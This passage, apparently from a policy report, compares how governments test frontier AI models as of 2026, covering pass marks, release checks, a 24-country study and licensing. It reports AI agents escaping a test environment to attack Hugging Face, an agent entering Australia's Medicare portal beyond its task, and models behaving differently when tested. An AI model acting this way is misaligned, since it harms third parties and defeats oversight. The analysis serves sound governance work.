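| **India:** advisory of March 2024 | Under-tested or unreliable models | – | – | – | A warning label | Advisory |
| **Singapore:** strategy, 2023 | – | Companies, with state help | – | – | – | Tasks for the government |
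| **Singapore:** testing tools | Any that a company chooses | The company or a hired tester | At any time, mostly through prompts | No pass mark | The company decides | None |

Most of the strategies name a tester, but none contains a consequence for failing a test.

China's filing test is the only one with published numerical pass marks, and it measures what a model writes, not whether it has dangerous abilities. Evaluators in the EU, the United States and Britain do look for such abilities, but no public authority there has published what result would bar a release. Officials can count bad answers fairly easily, but to set a limit on ability they would have to decide how much help with a weapon is too much, and then find a test that measures it.

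### What a careful reader could have inferred

Suppose a reader had each strategy on the day it appeared and knew nothing of what came later.

| Strategy | A fair inference about testing | What existed by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China, July 2017 | The state would develop test methods and certify AI products, probably under the science and industry ministries | The internet regulator required providers to test their services' content and file the results |
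| China, August 2025 | Filing would continue, with changes | Filing continued under a new national standard |
| UK, September 2021 | A white paper on regulation and a market for assurance | The white paper, a growing market, and a government institute that tests unreleased models |
| UK, January 2025 | The institute would keep testing by agreement | It did, apart from an interruption that the White House caused |
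| US, July 2025 | CAISI would test for cyber and weapons dangers by agreement | It did, but the NSA decided which models the new channel covered, and the government took two models off the market |
| EU, April and October 2025 | Relief for industry, with frontier safety left to the AI Act | Later deadlines for high-risk uses and an unchanged duty to test frontier models |
| South Korea, 2026 | Fewer obstacles to business | A duty to assess very large models, with no model publicly named |
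| Japan, December 2025 | A larger institute and voluntary testing | Voluntary testing, with orders to the institute to evaluate frontier models "proactively" |
| Australia, December 2025 | Existing laws, voluntary guidance and a new institute | The same, but with a promise of mandatory safeguards |
| India, March 2024 | Some research on safe AI | A safety institute and voluntary guidelines |
| Singapore, December 2023 | Voluntary tools | More voluntary tools and a permanent sandbox |

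The strategies were best at predicting which body would be responsible. The American, British, Japanese and Australian plans would have pointed a reader to the right institute, but this was easy to predict because each institute already existed or had been announced by the time the plan came out. China's 2017 plan is a harder test because it came six years before the filing rules, and it would have pointed a reader to the wrong ministry.

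The kinds of risk that would be tested were harder to predict. The American plan named cyberattacks and weapons, and evaluators later tested for both, though the June 2026 order covers only cyber abilities. China's State Council wrote about employment and social ethics in 2017, but China's later test focuses on political and other prohibited content.

No reader could have worked out a compute threshold, a pass mark or a power to stop a release from any of these documents. The EU and South Korea set such details, or the procedure for setting them, in statutes that predate the plans.

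The strategies added little to a crude guess about whether testing would be compulsory. Someone who predicted "no compulsory testing" for every country, without reading any strategy, would have been right about national rules in six of the nine cases. They would have been wrong about China, the EU and South Korea, but could have corrected the guess for the EU and South Korea by reading the law.

Hindsight makes the strategies look like better forecasts than they were, because anyone who knows the outcome can find a sentence that fits it. The strategies can also be checked over very different lengths of time, nine years for China's first plan and less than one for Japan's.

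### What else could have caused the testing

Even a correct forecast does not prove that the strategy caused the outcome. Other possible causes of the American changes of 2026 include new capabilities, incidents and conflicts over exports.

New AI capabilities best explain the timing of the June order. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026) identifies the catalyst as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two models that could find and exploit severe software flaws by themselves. The Action Plan had already recommended testing for such capabilities, but CAISI did not sign its three additional agreements until May, a month after Anthropic announced Mythos. The plan may still explain why the testing was set up as voluntary cooperation with federal agencies.

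Incidents came too late to explain the order. Trump set the August deadline on 2 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the administration completed its framework weeks after rogue agents had breached companies. The attack could therefore have changed the framework's contents, which outsiders cannot check. Incidents better explain the September accord, in which companies promised to stop their models from hacking, and the wider duties that Australia announced in November.

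The third cause, a conflict over exports, produced the strongest measure. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes these events. The think tank criticizes the administration but concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

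Nothing in the Action Plan's passages on evaluation suggested such controls. The government may have imposed them because it was concerned about the models' abilities, because it wanted to keep the models from foreigners, or because of the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic, which had been running since February. These motives are hard to separate because the government has published no test result or threshold that would justify the decision.

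### A study of 24 countries

The World Internet Conference's report of November 2026 allows a broader check of how far countries' testing matches their plans. It covers 24 countries, including eight of the nine cases here. It does not include the EU as a unit, but it counts EU regulations for France, Germany and Italy.

The researchers answered 130 detailed yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has an official channel for reporting AI incidents. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators in six areas, and graded each country S, A, B, C or D on each indicator. They describe grades S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026, and official actions count if they took place between January 2024 and that date.

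| Area | Share of grades that are S or A |
|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% |
| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% |
| International coordination and capacity building | 41% |
| Verification and compliance | 36% |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% |

Technical safety has four indicators, so the 34 percent is about 33 of the 96 grades given to the 24 countries. Fewer than 40 percent of the countries have stable arrangements for red teaming, system-level evaluation and safety audits, and only 5 have them for controlling deployment. A country with a national strategy and an ethics code but no legislation or binding rules gets only a C for its laws and policies.

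These figures fit the pattern in the comparison table, where governments have set up institutions more often than tests with consequences. They are less informative about testing before release, because pre-release review is one question within each of three indicators and no grade measures it alone. A country can get an A for red teaming without any arrangement for reviewing models before release, if its institutions have published results for particular models and for whole systems or agents. Britain's publications would help its red-teaming grade in this way.

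The deployment grade has the opposite problem, because a country can get an A only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country whose regulator has strong powers but has not used them gets a B at most. The European Commission had been able to enforce its duties for frontier models for less than a month when the study closed. The cut-off also excludes the White House accord and Australia's promised safeguards.

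The researchers relied on public documents, so a "no" means only that they found no evidence. This is a serious limitation for the United States, because classified tests leave little public evidence. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reported on 13 October that the federal framework was still unpublished and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

Authorship also matters, because Beijing institutions dominated the writing group. Zeng Yi, who works at Renmin University and a Beijing safety institute, led the study with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Contributors included staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, which are subject to China's rules. In *China's AI initiative focuses on openness, risk management*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Zeng (2026) praised China's "rapidly maturing governance framework". These ties do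 not show that the grades favour China, and the World Internet Conference published no overall scores or ranking. But the choice of questions can favour a system. For instance, a filing requirement counts as a deployment control whether or not the filing covers dangerous abilities.

### When each system checks a model

Most checks take place around release, which is a visible event with a date. A government also has clear authority over what a company sells in the country, but less over what the company does in a laboratory abroad.

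Some rules apply earlier. China's ethics committees review certain projects before they begin, and the EU requires developers to give notice once they know that training will pass the threshold. Neither step measures what the model can do. South Korea's life-cycle duty could produce test results during development, but only for models that meet its narrow conditions.

California requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using models internally before release. Lawyers dispute whether the EU's duties apply at this stage. The White House accord also covers training. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), its signatories agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing outside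 systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due a month later. Companies write these standards themselves, and no agency can fine them if the standards are weak.

At release, China requires a filing, the EU requires a risk assessment and California requires a published report. CAISI, the NSA and AISI also run voluntary tests at this stage, although the US federal testing starts somewhat earlier, before trusted partners receive a model.

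After release, governments rely mainly on incident reports and powers to restrict a service. Illinois will add annual independent compliance audits from 2028 (Tam, *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, 2026). New York has founded a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, to evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state review companies' safety frameworks (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The centre could examine a model at any stage if the developer gave it access, but the law does not require developers to do so.

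### What a check at release misses

In the summer of 2026, unreleased models did harm before they reached the stage at which most governments examine them. An internal OpenAI agent entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal, and agents that had escaped from a test environment attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic had similar incidents, and CBS News reported in September on the fourth incident the company had disclosed.

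A perfect test on the day before launch would not have prevented any of this, and a somewhat earlier review might not have revealed it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to document the Medicare breach, so a 30-day government review that began on the day of the breach could have ended more than three weeks before OpenAI had a record of what its agent had done.

Testing also carries its own risk, since the Hugging Face attack came out of an evaluation. Evaluators bring out a model's full abilities by giving it tools and removing safeguards, which also makes it easier for the model to escape. A law that requires more such tests without specifying how evaluators must isolate the model may create some of the danger the tests are meant to reveal. A complete policy on testers' access to models would therefore cover the security of the test environment, whether the tester is a company or a government.

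The June order treated break-ins by AI mainly as crimes that people commit with it. In section 4 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump told the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. That approach fits a criminal who instructs an agent to steal data, but it fits the Medicare case poorly because the agent's task was to research medical spending.

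As an alternative, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Such a law could apply to training, testing and internal use before there is a product. California already combines the two approaches by basing its main duties on both the developer's revenue and the model's training compute. A rule based only on company size would miss a small developer with a very capable model, so a compute threshold remains useful as a second criterion for coverage.

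### What a test result can prove

Evaluators learn more from finding a dangerous ability than from not finding one. If a model breaks into a simulated power company, it has that ability, but a failure could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the evaluators missed it. Models can also behave differently when tested, and better tests do not entirely solve this problem, because a model that recognises one test may recognise the next.

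Rare behaviour is also difficult to find, even in a model that behaves the same way everywhere. If a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* test runs is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose an agent leaves its permitted environment once in 10,000 runs. An evaluator who makes 300 runs has about a 3 percent chance of seeing it happen, and would need about 30,000 runs to have a 95 percent chance. If customers start a million runs a day, it will happen about 100 times a day. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach after reviewing billions of runs, a review that no outside evaluator could repeat in a month.

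Results also depend on the choice of test. The World Internet Conference's writing group notes that different benchmarks and red-team tasks may lead to different conclusions about the same model. It recommends that evaluators report separately what a model can do without safeguards and what risk remains with them on. Regulators need both findings, especially the first if the developer plans to publish the weights.

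These limits are a reason to treat a pass with caution, but not to stop testing. AISI's figures for GPT-6 Astra gave OpenAI specific information about a dangerous behaviour, even though no number of runs without dangerous behaviour would have proved the model safe.

### Should governments license releases?

Under a release licence, a developer could not offer a covered model until a public authority had approved it. The American bill for NSA review and the British business committee's proposal both come close to this. Supporters can point to the conduct of Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders cited their recent decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet their safety standards (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). A licence would impose similar restraint on a competitor that preferred not to pause.

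In the United States, the government already influences releases informally. The Center for American Progress and the blogger thezvi, in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, both say the federal framework is voluntary in name only. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The word "licensing" in RANE's title is a slight exaggeration, since companies can still launch a model without applying for approval, though the export controls on Anthropic give them a reason to ask the government first.

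Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created a formal permit system in the June order without an existing statute or a new one from Congress, and that courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The export controls avoided this obstacle because they restricted particular models under existing government powers. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to replace this improvised approach with a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure and court review. It warns that an administration could otherwise secretly give one political party early access to a new model before an election and deny it to the other.

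Fifty evaluators working for a month at $30,000 each would cost $1.5 million. Although opponents of licensing object to its cost, this is about half a percent of the example model's estimated training cost. Computing time and legal work would add to it.

Delay is a better objection. Thezvi considers 90 days longer than a product cycle, and thinks the cut to 30 days was probably right. If the example developer earns $500 million a year and its new model would raise revenue by a fifth, a month's delay costs it roughly $8 million. It might lose more if a competitor launched first. Requiring a licence for all models sold in a country would delay domestic and foreign rivals alike, but would not slow them in other markets. RANE therefore warns that American restrictions could help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad.

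Many voters seem willing to accept some delay. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* cites polling in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. The poll question was not about licences, and Wiblin himself supports such rules. He doubts that a strong bill would survive a presidential veto, which Congress can override only with 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

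The most serious objection is that the tests are immature. An official who must approve or reject a model needs a cutoff score, and evaluators cannot yet say with confidence which score separates a safe model from a dangerous one. If the cutoff is too strict, the official blocks useful models, including some that would help defenders repair software. If it is too loose, a dangerous model goes on sale with a government licence, and customers may trust it more than they would have without one.

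An opinion article in the Washington Examiner concludes that voluntary testing by CAISI is enough because it can give the government early warning without a licensing system. Voluntary testing works as long as developers cooperate, but it gives officials no way to respond when a company refuses access or releases a model despite a worrying report.

The weakness of the tests is a reason not to make a licence depend on a score, but it is much less of a reason to reject a rule that developers must run specified tests in a secure environment, give an outside evaluator enough access, and show the results to an authority before launch. Officials would not have to certify any model as safe under such a rule. The authority could briefly delay a model's release if it found a specific and serious danger, and a court could review that decision.

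A stricter rule is easier to justify for downloadable weights, because their release cannot be undone. The World Internet Conference report recommends releasing open models in phases, according to their capabilities and the risk of misuse. Under such a rule, the developer of the example model could open its hosted service next month if testing had already begun. It would publish the weights only after evaluators had tested a version that does not refuse requests and people had used the hosted service long enough to expose problems the tests had missed.
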